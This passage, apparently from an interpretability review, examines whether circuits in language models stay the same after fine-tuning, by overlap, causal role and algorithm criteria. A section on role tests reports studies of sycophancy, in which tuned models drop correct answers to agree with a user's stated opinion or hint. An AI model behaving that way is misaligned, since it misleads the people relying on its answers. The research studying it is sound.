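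The threshold network shows that two circuits found in the same, unchanged network may not overlap at all. Suppose we score each unit by how much the output changes, on average, when we switch the unit off, and keep units that score above 0.5. On the inputs 2, 0.5 and -3, *h1* scores 1/3 and *h2* scores 2/3, so the circuit is *h2* alone. On the inputs 3, 0.5 and -2, the scores are reversed and the circuit is *h1* alone. Retention and Jaccard similarity are therefore both 0. With a cut-off of 0.3, both sets of inputs would give a circuit containing both units, and the overlap would be complete.

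*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the floor in five Pythia models. In the main task, the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it by copying. The discovery method removes an edge if replacing its activation barely changes the model's output. The study used several word sets that differed in how common the words were, and ran discovery three times on each set, with fresh prompts each time.

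| Pythia model | edges in the graph | share kept in the circuit | Jaccard similarity between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.795 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.589 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.446 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.478 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.385 |

For two circuits of equal size, a Jaccard similarity of 0.385 means that about 56% of the edges are retained. A researcher who compared one such run on Pythia-1.4B before training with one run after it could report that training had replaced nearly half of the circuit's edges, even if it had replaced none. Random edge sets would share about 3%, so the reruns overlap far more than chance would predict but far less than a reader might assume.

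The choice of cut-off also affects overlap scores. Moving one step up or down the study's scale of cut-offs changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. If a smaller circuit sits entirely inside one twice as large, their Jaccard similarity is 50%, and retention is 100% if the smaller circuit is treated as the old one or 50% if the larger one is.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reached similar conclusions with EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement and ran circuit discovery on each sample. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561, compared with 0.790 when they generated new prompts and 0.799 when they paraphrased the existing ones. Changing the method's settings could lower the overlap with a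 typical circuit to below 0.1. The instruction-tuned Llama was about as unstable as the base version, which suggests that instruction tuning leaves the noise floor roughly unchanged.

The instability comes partly from the model and partly from the shortcuts that reduce the computation needed for discovery. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect still varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. When they estimated the effects from gradients instead, the variation was larger than the average. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard similarity under resampling is above 0.8.

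Prompt wording can matter even more than these averages suggest. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 individual prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues found much higher overlap after paraphrasing, but they averaged over many prompts and did not paraphrase this task. Wu and colleagues also developed a scoring method that made circuits at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG did, and often more stable, but it did not remove the effect of templates. A comparison between a base model and a tuned one therefore needs to use the same templates for both. If the tuned model gets prompts in a chat format and the base model gets plain text, some of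 the difference between their circuits may come from the format.

### Several circuits for one task

An unstable result could mean that circuit discovery keeps missing parts of a single true circuit, or that the model has several circuits that each work on their own. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that could identify who received the gift with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%, yet both chose the right name every time.

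The penalty was designed to produce different circuits, so this doesn't show how often ordinary reruns differ. Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times without the penalty, changing only the random starting values of the mask. The circuits had 987 edges on average, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them. Three edges came closest to a common core, choosing the right name 86.7% of the time by themselves. When the search couldn't use any of the three, the circuits it found were right only 52.3% of the time, close to guessing between the two names. But removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. When Chen and colleagues split the task in two by the order in which the names appear, the search found accurate circuits for each half without the three edges.

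*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found more overlap between circuits. In every model with more than 70M parameters, the edges shared by most of the word sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges that appeared for only one word set rarely reappeared on a rerun, and they helped about as much on other words as on their own. The study concludes that its circuits carry out the same computation despite their different structures. To check that its tests could detect a real difference, it trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished them.

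The two results probably differ because the searches used different goals. Chen and colleagues mostly required a circuit to get the task right, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* required it to match the model's whole output distribution. When Chen and colleagues used both goals with the same discovery method, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.064 for the task goal and 0.340 for the full distribution. Many different sets of edges can rank the right name above the wrong one, but fewer can reproduce the probability of every word.

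If several circuits can each do the task, low overlap between a base model's circuit and a tuned model's is weak evidence that the old one has disappeared, because both circuits may be present in both models. High overlap is also inconclusive, because circuits for different tasks share many parts. In the arithmetic study, the top 100 edges for addition and subtraction included 51 of the top 100 for multiplication and division. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a finding by Merullo and colleagues (2024) that two different tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of their heads. A tuned model's 68% retention could therefore reflect general-purpose heads that almost any task would use.

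A fair test would run discovery several times on each model and check whether circuits from different models overlap less than circuits from the same model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* made this comparison between word sets in Pythia-1.4B. The overlap was 0.385 for reruns on the same set and 0.366 across sets, so almost all of the apparent difference between sets also appeared between reruns. It would also help to discard circuits with low faithfulness on the data used to find them. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a simpler gradient method that kept 5% of edges produced circuits with a faithfulness below 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases, while EAP-IG produced none in 69 cases.

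### Heads that drop out and return

In the reinforcement-learning run that Rojas Nunez and colleagues tracked by epoch, retention rose from 69.8% to 72.5%, or by about 8 heads out of 297. They suggest that continued training can recover parts of the circuit that it had disrupted. But they report no reruns on an unchanged model, so the search might vary by 8 heads without any further training. This is a serious possibility because a head can leave or rejoin the circuit when its mask value moves slightly across the cut-off. Chen and colleagues found that learned masks can be very unstable, although their masks covered edges and kept far smaller circuits.

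The main comparison gives a larger estimate. The paper describes reinforcement learning as starting from the supervised model. If that was the model whose circuit kept 52% of the base heads, at least 48 heads were missing after supervised training and present again after reinforcement learning. But the paper's plot of retention by epoch starts both methods at 100%, as if each had begun from the base model, so it is uncertain whether reinforcement learning came after supervised training.

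Even if the heads did return, training need not have rebuilt them. A head drops out of a circuit when its effect on the output falls below the cut-off, but it is still in the network, and its weights may have hardly moved. A small change elsewhere could bring it back, much as raising *s* from 0.3 to 1 would restore both units of the threshold network. Whether the circuit ceased to exist in between depends on the criterion.

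The returning heads also had less influence. Rojas Nunez and colleagues scored how strongly the retained heads affected the model's answers, and this score fell from 15.8 to 10.6 in the same epoch that retention rose and the list of heads became more like the base model's.

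## Sameness as the same causal role in the same parts

Overlap scores compare which heads belong to a circuit, but a head can stay in the circuit while its causal role changes. The causal-role criterion compares the roles instead. A component keeps its role if interventions on it have the same kind of effect on the same later components and on the output, even if the effect becomes stronger or weaker. The circuit counts as the same one if its components keep their roles.

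Whether a component appears to have kept its causal role can depend on the intervention. Suppose the two units of the threshold network have swapped, so that *h1* now handles the numbers that are too low. Setting *h1* to 3 on *x* = 0.5 raises the output from 0 to 3 in both versions, so this test does not reveal the swap. But if we save each version's value of *h1* at *x* = 2 and patch it into that version's run on *x* = 0.5, the output rises to 1 in the original and stays at 0 after the swap, because *h1* is now inactive at *x* = 2. Patching in saved activations tests both how a component affects the output and which inputs activate it.

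### Default and potential roles

A component's default role is what it contributes in ordinary runs on the inputs in question. Its potential role is what it would contribute if something activated it. In the *s* = 0.3 version of the threshold network, *h1* has no default role at *x* = 2, but it keeps its potential role. The toxic neurons that tuning bypassed in GPT-2 medium are a similar case.

Removing a component tests its default role, and activating it tests its potential role. Two researchers who each ran a different one of these tests on the same tuned model could disagree about whether the role had survived.

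### Seven boxes and four models

Prakash and colleagues' study of box tracking is the best-known test of the criterion. A prompt lists seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". The right continuation is "apple", and picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

The base model was Meta's Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B is a version tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot, and Goat-7B is a version tuned on arithmetic with LoRA. Prakash and colleagues trained the fourth model, FLoat-7B, on the same arithmetic data without LoRA.

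They found the circuit with path patching, which changes what one component sends to a particular later component and leaves its other connections alone. They worked backwards from the output and found four groups of heads in Llama. In the order in which information flows, these are:

- 5 Structure Readers, which act where the prompt first mentions the queried box and collect information about that phrase.
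- 20 Position Detectors, which act at the box's label in the final question and work out where in the list the right object is.
- 7 Position Transmitters, which move this information to the last token.
- 40 Value Fetchers, which use it to attend to the right object and copy its name to the output.

The total of 72 counts a head once for each position where it acts. Head 23 in layer 11 is in three of the groups, so a head can have several roles even within one model.

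Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 entries in each tuned model, replaced each remaining head's output with its average, and left all the MLPs on. They measured accuracy on 500 prompts.

| model | full model | 72 base-circuit entries | faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

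Random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 0.01. In Goat and FLoat, the old circuit by itself did better than the full Llama model, although their arithmetic training did not involve boxes. But faithfulness is a share of total accuracy, most of which existed before tuning. Tuning raised accuracy by 0.16 in both arithmetic models, and the old circuit alone accounts for less than half of that gain, 0.07 in Goat and 0.06 in FLoat.

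When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat afresh, they found a circuit with 175 entries in each. Their group-by-group comparison shows that, in each model, only 54 of the Llama circuit's 72 entries reappeared in the same group, so 18 dropped out and 121 were new. Retention is 75% and Jaccard similarity is 28%. They describe the new circuits as roughly supersets of the Llama circuit, but a full superset would have kept all 72 entries and added 103, giving a Jaccard similarity of 41%.

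The size of the new circuits also depends partly on the researchers' choices, because path patching gives no natural cut-off. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 candidates in Llama but 200 in each arithmetic model, then removed those that contributed little.

### Assigning jobs with masks

To find out what each group does, they used desiderata-based component masking (Davies et al., 2023), which starts from pairs of prompts designed so that the answer after patching shows what information the patched heads carry.

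In a shortened example, the original prompt has a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and its question is about Box X. The alternative prompt has a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. The researcher saves the heads' outputs on the alternative prompt and patches them into the run on the original.

| property the heads might carry | box queried in the alternative prompt | answer if they carry it |
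|---|---|---|
| the object's name | B | cup |
| the box's label | Y | pot |
| the object's position in the list | C | cross |

If the heads carry the object's name, the model outputs "cup", which isn't in the original prompt. If they carry the label, they redirect the model to Box Y of the original prompt, and it outputs "pot". If they carry the position, they redirect it to the third object, and it outputs "cross".

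To choose which heads to patch, the method trains a mask value for each head, like the search that Rojas Nunez and colleagues used. Its training uses 1,000 prompt pairs and raises the logit of the expected answer, with a small penalty for each replaced head. The heads still replaced at the end carry the property. Because training adjusts all the mask values together, it can find heads that work only in combination, which patching one head at a time would miss.

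In Llama, the masks for the object's name selected all 40 Value Fetchers, and the masks for position selected 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors. Prakash and colleagues found no clear job for the Structure Readers, so they named that group after what its heads attend to.

The heads' roles are also less clear-cut than their names suggest. In tests that varied irrelevant details, such as commas or extra text, patching the Position Transmitters produced the expected answer in only 34% to 38% of cases. That is well above the 14% expected from guessing, but the heads don't control the answer by themselves.

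"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" tested the causal-role criterion by taking the groups of heads that its masks had selected in Llama and patching the heads at the same layer and index in the three tuned models. Each group still carried the same property. The Value Fetchers became better at retrieving the right object in all three models, by 20% in Goat, while the position heads improved only in FLoat.

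The individual heads changed more than the groups did. Five heads that were Value Fetchers in Llama appear in Goat's circuit only as Position Transmitters, and one of them, head 13 in layer 15, changed the same way in FLoat. These heads now affect the answer mainly by guiding the Value Fetchers. They may not carry position, because a new set of masks selected only 15 of Goat's 28 Position Transmitters as carrying position.

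### Patching between models

Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model activation patching to find which step had improved. This method patches activations between two models run on the same prompt, whereas ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. They ran Goat on a prompt, saved the outputs of one group of heads, and ran Llama on the same prompt with those outputs patched in at the same addresses. They repeated this with FLoat in place of Goat.

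Patching in the Value Fetchers alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the tuned model. Patching in the Position Transmitters gave a smaller but substantial gain. Llama could therefore use activations from its tuned versions, even though tuning might have changed how the heads encode information.

They concluded that the Value Fetchers produce an improved representation of the right object. The heads' outputs did improve, but that doesn't show that tuning changed the heads. Suppose tuning raises *s* in the threshold network from 1 to 2 and leaves both units unchanged. At *x* = 2 the tuned signal is 4, *h1* is 3 and the answer is 3. Patching this *h1* into the base network makes its answer 3 too. The patch transfers the entire effect of tuning, although the change was in the signal that *h1* receives.

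Value Fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs include any improvement from the steps before them. The gain from patching the Position Transmitters suggests that part of the improvement came from earlier steps. Prakash and colleagues also patched the heads selected in the larger, rediscovered circuits, so the experiment cannot separate improvement in the old heads from the contribution of new ones.

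### From the same jobs to the same mechanism

The paper concludes that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it. This conclusion depends on three premises, each of which is true on one reading and false on another.

| premise | holds if it means | fails if it means |
|---|---|---|
| the base circuit is present in the tuned models | the old heads still give 88% to 97% of the accuracy | the old heads account for the improvement in Goat and FLoat |
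| the old heads do the same jobs | each group as a whole carries the same property | every head stays in its group |
| the new heads do the old jobs | the heads selected by the masks carry the same property as before | all the new heads have a known job |

The last premise is the weakest. The masks selected between 45% and 55% of the position heads in the arithmetic models, compared with about 70% in Llama. The number of Structure Readers, whose function was already unclear, increased from 5 to 39 in Goat and 38 in FLoat.

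The conclusion therefore follows only in a limited sense. The old heads are still sufficient for most of the performance, and as groups they still do the same kind of work. In Vicuna they also remain nearly the whole mechanism, but Goat and FLoat need other heads to reach their full accuracy. "Enhanced" covers both the old heads getting better and new heads joining them. The causal-role criterion concerns the same components, so it supports only the claim about the old heads.

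Many of the heads that Goat's circuit adds may not be new. Llama's own heads may already have been able to play the same role, or already played part of it but fell below the cut-off. When Prakash and colleagues ran Llama with only the 175 entries from Goat's circuit, using Llama's own heads and holding the rest at their averages, its accuracy at tracking boxes rose from 0.66 to 0.77. They suspect that some of the remaining heads work against the right answer. The same test with FLoat's circuit raised Llama's accuracy by only 0.03, so abilities already present in Llama's heads explain less of FLoat's improvement.

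### Role tests after instruction tuning

Later studies repeated these comparisons for other behaviours. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied why a model drops a correct answer when a user states a wrong one. Using four-option questions, the researchers ran the model with and without the user's opinion, then replaced each attention head's output in the first run with its output from the second. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (a full return to the original answer).

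Researchers found two groups of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The opinion heads, all in layers 0 to 16, carry the user's stated opinion. The retrieval heads, in later layers, fetch the answer whether or not the user states one.

They then compared the ten strongest heads of each group with those in the base model.

| | opinion heads | retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| shared among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
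| correlation of effects in the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| average effect in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| average effect in the tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Both groups kept their roles, but only the opinion heads gained influence. The doubling of their effect is probably an overestimate, because the average covers the heads that were strongest in the tuned model, and choosing them that way favours heads that happened to score higher there. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the tuned model than in the base model. The tuned model also received its prompts in chat format and the base model in plain text, so format may account for some of the difference.

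*Many Biases, One Circuit* directly tested the effect of format by measuring how often several kinds of hint, such as "I think the answer is B", made a model abandon a correct answer. In three tuned models, restoring eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads.

Most of the base models already followed hints in plain text. In chat format they rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so a hint had few correct answers to change. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 general assistant examples, none with hints, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Restoring eight heads found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the answers that hints had changed.

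Even this much training wasn't always necessary. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate of following hints from 0.22 to 0.69, on questions where a tuned model follows the hint. So in chat format, these heads had a potential role that either a little training or a suitable context could make their default.

The study also copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into tuned models, and the rate of following hints barely changed. This rules out those weights as the source of the difference, but a copied head still receives its input from the tuned layers before it. The difference could come from that input, as in the threshold network when only *s* changes.

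Less detailed comparisons have similar results. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that the heads it associates with tasks largely overlap between base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families and have comparable causal effects, although the base models have fewer of them for most tasks. *Weight Patching* (2026) finds that important heads in instruction-tuned Llama models attend more to the instruction than the same heads do in the base model.

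*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) suggests that tuning can also add a mechanism without replacing the old one. The heads that infer a task from examples seemed unchanged after tuning, but the tuned models appeared to have gained another way to infer the task. A researcher who tested only the old heads would find that they still play the same causal role, and would miss the new mechanism.

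### Role tests after reinforcement learning

*Many Biases, One Circuit* also compared models just before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, in the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 families. The effect of hints grew in 12 of 13 tests. To locate the change, it ran each version of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B with the other version's attention patterns in six middle layers. For hints that suggested an answer, this swap moved the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

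At first, some random sets of layers in Tulu produced shifts just as large, which broke a rule set in advance. Those sets included a layer with an important head from the circuit. New random sets that avoided all the relevant layers moved the effect by less than 30%.

The six layers lie just below the heads that attend most to the hinted answer. Adjusting only those heads did not move Tulu's behaviour towards the other version, and moved OLMo's less than halfway. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened the hint's effect largely by changing attention in the layers that feed the circuit. A role test limited to the circuit's best-known heads would have missed most of this change.

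Single heads played a larger part in another study, *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It used Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering, or answer directly when the prompt includes an empty reasoning section. Reinforcement learning in the direct mode raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 competition problems from 17% to 43%. Before this training, the model scored 74% in its reasoning mode.

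Zhu and colleagues first looked for the heads that keep the original model in direct mode. They blocked attention to the empty section in the 5% of heads that attended to it most. This moved the model's activations 66% to 88% of the way towards reasoning mode, depending on model size. Blocking the same number of random heads moved the activations by at most 4%.

Then they applied cross-model patching from the trained model to the original, one head at a time. Patching one head produced 44% of the shift that reinforcement learning had caused in the 8-billion-parameter model, and patching another produced 54% in the smallest model. In all three model sizes, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% of heads that had kept the original model in direct mode.

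These percentages measure a shift in activations on fixed text, not a gain in accuracy. The evidence on accuracy comes from patching a small part of the activations, chosen to separate the two modes, in every layer but the last. Restoring the original values in the trained 8-billion-parameter model removed 75% of its accuracy gain, and putting the trained values into the original model produced 50% of the gain.

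Whether these heads kept their role depends on how we describe it. They still control which mode the model is in, but after reinforcement learning they are less effective at keeping it in direct mode when the prompt contains the empty section.

### Jobs that reverse and return

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, found more drastic changes in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences such as "Mark gave flowers to". When they trained the model on correct examples, existing heads played the same roles more strongly and new heads joined them. The average logit advantage of the right name over the repeated one rose from 3.55 to 11.56 after three passes through the data, and to 26.83 after a hundred. Heads outside the original circuit contributed 2.2 to the circuit's score after three passes but 0.41 after a hundred, so the original heads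 eventually accounted for almost all of the score. This contrasts with Goat and FLoat, though here the model was trained on the task itself.

The model was then trained to give the repeated name instead. After five passes, the right name's advantage over the repeated one was -11.06. The heads that had copied the right name now raised the repeated name's score, and another group that had lowered the right name's score now lowered the repeated name's. Retraining on correct examples restored the heads' original roles and made the heads better at them than before.

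All the heads stayed in the same positions throughout, and most of the change was within the circuit, so a list of components could look much the same at each stage. By the causal-role criterion, the circuit was no longer the same after the corrupted training, although the two groups still counteracted each other.

A head's job can also change during a model's original training. Induction heads find a previous occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 language models and found that many of the heads that encode which task a prompt demonstrates had earlier been induction heads.

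### Backup components

Many tests of a component's causal role remove the component and measure the effect on the output. The result can be misleading if backup components take over.

We can add a backup unit, *b* = ReLU(*a* - 1 - *h1*), to the threshold network and include its output in the sum. At *x* = 2, *h1* is 1 and *b* is 0. If we set *h1* to 0, *b* becomes 1 and the answer doesn't change. Now suppose training silences *h1* permanently, so that *b* supplies *h1*'s contribution to the sum in every run.

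| version | output at *x* = 2 | output at *x* = 2 with *h1* removed | output at *x* = 0.5 with *h1* patched in from *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| backup, *h1* working | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| backup, *h1* silenced | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a backup present, removing *h1* has no effect, whether or not *h1* works. A researcher could conclude that *h1* had no role in either version, when training had ended its role. Patching in its saved activation reveals the difference. Conversely, if training weakens the backup and leaves *h1* alone, removing *h1* begins to matter, and *h1* can wrongly appear to have gained a role.

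Real models compensate similarly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed during factual recall, another increased its effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of the compensation came from the normalisation before the output, which rescales the residual stream when a head's contribution is missing, and this part doesn't require any particular component to take over.

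Compensation may also affect the box-tracking results. When Prakash and colleagues removed all the Value Fetchers from the full models, Llama's accuracy fell to 0.19, close to chance, but the arithmetic models Goat and FLoat still reached 0.41 and 0.51. The researchers suggest that their search missed some heads that fetch objects, or that backup heads became active. Either way, the arithmetic models could do much of the Value Fetchers' job without the heads identified as doing it.

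Further training can also turn a backup into a regular part of the circuit. Head 10 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is one of the backup heads for copying names. Chhabra and colleagues found that after three passes of training on correct examples, it copied names in ordinary runs, and its direct contribution to the right name's logit rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Removing it alone would have had little effect before this training and more afterwards, although the head could already copy names.

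*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes how much of this compensation comes from dormant parts. It argues that some heads act as counterweights, constantly opposing the main heads in the intact model. Removing the main heads also removes much of that opposition, so the output falls less than expected and a backup seems to have switched on. In the name-completion circuit, all seven heads that fitted its account were counterweights. Researchers can measure a counterweight's default role without removing anything, so comparing each head's contribution in ordinary runs before and after tuning would help distinguish counterweights from true backups.

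## Sameness as the same algorithm, wherever it is located

The causal-role criterion follows particular components, so it counts a circuit as changed whenever training moves a role to a different head. If the two units of the threshold network swap roles, the network still checks for numbers that are too high, checks for numbers that are too low, and adds the results. The algorithm criterion counts this as the same circuit because the computations are the same, whichever units carry them out.

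### Matching a procedure to a network

To apply the criterion, a researcher has to show that a network carries out a given sequence of computations. The usual framework is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out in *Causal Abstraction* as a common theory for interpretability methods.

The researcher writes down a high-level procedure, a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one. An alignment assigns each variable its own group of activations in the network, with a function that computes the variable's value from that group, and ignores any remaining activations. The researcher then changes a variable in the procedure and makes the matching change in the network. The procedure is an abstraction of the network if the two agree after every such change.

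The change is usually an interchange intervention, which is activation patching done on the network and the procedure at once, with values from a second, donor input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input-donor pairs for which the network and the procedure then give the same final answer. If the donor is the same as the input, the test only compares their ordinary answers, so the behaviour criterion is a special case of this one.

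Here are two procedures for the threshold network's task:

- The two-sided procedure computes *over* (how far *x* is above 1, or 0) and *under* (how far *x* is below -1, or 0), and answers *over* + *under*.
- The size-first procedure computes *size*, the absolute value of *x*, and answers how far *size* is above 1, or 0.

In the original network, we align *over* with *h1*, *under* with *h2*, and *size* with *h1* and *h2* together. In the two-stage version, let *p* = ReLU(*a*) and *q* = ReLU(-*a*) be the units that add up to *m*. We align *over* with *p*, *under* with *q*, and *size* with *m*. The table shows what happens when the input is -3 and the donor is 2.

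| procedure | value from donor | procedure's answer | original network | two-stage version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-sided | *over* = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | *h1* = 1, *h2* = 2, answer 3 | *p* = 2, *q* = 3, answer 4 |
| size-first | *size* = 2 | 1 | *h1* = 1, *h2* = 0, answer 1 | *m* = 2, answer 1 |

The two-sided procedure matches the original network for every pair of numbers because it describes the two units. In the two-stage version, it fails when the input is negative and the donor is positive, as in this case. When all the numbers are more than 1 away from zero and are equally often positive and negative, its accuracy for *over* is 75%.

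The size-first procedure passes in both networks, even though the original never computes the size of *x*. It passes because *h1* and *h2* together carry everything the output depends on. Copying both from the donor therefore always produces the donor's answer, as copying *size* does in the procedure.

This alignment fails the strict definition. At *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.5 both units are 0, but *size* is 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other, so no function could compute *size* from the pair. Geiger and colleagues point out that the abstraction fails when one set of activations corresponds to two values of a variable. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't reflect the failure, because it is based only on final answers.

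But even under the strict definition, we can wrongly attribute the procedure to the network in another way. We can align *size* with the incoming signal *a* and read it off as the absolute value of *a*. Every intervention on *a* then matches, although the network has not yet computed anything, because the alignment itself computes the absolute value.

### How much work the alignment may do

The alignment needs some flexibility, because a variable in a real network may be spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two units encode two yes-or-no inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Neither unit matches either input, but after a rotation each coordinate matches one of them. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, learns such a rotation by gradient descent, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with the donor's, and rotates back.

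Some features may not lie along straight directions, which is an argument for allowing maps more complex than rotations. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly, a complex enough map can identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables from it. In their experiments, untrained language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name-completion task. The map needed for a perfect score became simpler during training, so its complexity is somewhat informative, but they found no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

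Restricting the maps to simple ones doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding to a language model a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female and feeds into nothing. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A third direction lies at 45 degrees to both. Swapping in a donor's value along this third direction shifts the value along the verb direction by half the difference in the gender neuron. If that neuron's values are large enough, changing "man" to "woman" in the donor turns "is" into "are". The test would then indicate that the model has a rule linking gender to verb number, although the neuron has no effect when the model runs normally.

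They also found such features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A base model and its tuned version could therefore both score perfectly because of the same spurious link.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

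Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid choosing a procedure at all. They ask whether two models share an algorithm without saying what it is. Their principle is that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they sample some:

1. For each model, find components that don't affect its performance on the task, such as attention heads outside the known circuit.
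2. Alter some of those components to get variants of the model. The variants should still use the same algorithm, because the parts that carry it out are untouched.
3. Take two variants of model A and one of model B, and compare their hidden activations. The distance between two models is the error left after predicting each one's activations from the other's with a linear formula.
4. Record a 1 if the two A variants are at least as close to each other as the first is to the B variant, and a 0 otherwise. Do the same with the models' roles reversed.
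5. Repeat, and average the total per round. The score, called congruity, is 1 - |average - 1|.

If the two families of variants never mix, each round gives two 1s and congruity is 0. If nothing distinguishes them, each comparison is a coin toss, so each round gives one 1 on average and congruity is 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on a task where they knew the algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, and they wrote six algorithms for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it with 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 heads per layer. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

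| comparison | average congruity |
|---|---|
| among the four sorting algorithms | 0.43 |
| between sorting and counting algorithms | 0.01 |
| within the GPT-2 family and within the Pythia family, name completion | 0.73 and 0.92 |
| between GPT-2 and Pythia, name completion | 0.13 |

Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity scores with each other. The intermediate score among the sorting algorithms suggests that congruity can reflect partial similarity, but it also means that an intermediate score doesn't show whether two models use the same algorithm.

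For the name-completion task, Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with the outputs those heads gave when the two names were swapped. The results agree with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit shared by GPT-2 small and medium and another shared across Pythia models. But two pairs from different families, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, scored higher than expected, and the reason is unclear. The families also differ in training data and architecture, so some of the gap could reflect general family resemblance. The list task is better evidence because its networks varied in size and shape within each algorithm.

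### What a base and tuned pair would need

Sun and Toneva didn't compare a base model with its tuned version, and no published follow-up seems to have done so. The method is attractive for this comparison because it works without matching components by location or guessing the algorithm. It also needs only some components that can safely be altered, not a minimal circuit.

However, congruity may well give high scores too easily. Sun and Toneva also used it to compare two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word in ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. They treated ordinary text as a control, yet the score was 0.48, higher than the average among the four sorting algorithms. One network can score as fairly similar to itself on two different tasks, probably because the tasks share most of its activations.

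A tuned model starts as a copy of its base, so the same effect should be strong in tuned models. If altering unimportant heads moves the activations further than tuning did, the two families of variants will mix and the score will approach 1, whether or not tuning changed the algorithm. Sun and Toneva allow for this in their analysis, where the guarantee weakens when a network that uses one algorithm has activations close to those of networks that use another. Anyone applying the method to tuned models would first have to check it on a pair in which training is known to have replaced the algorithm.

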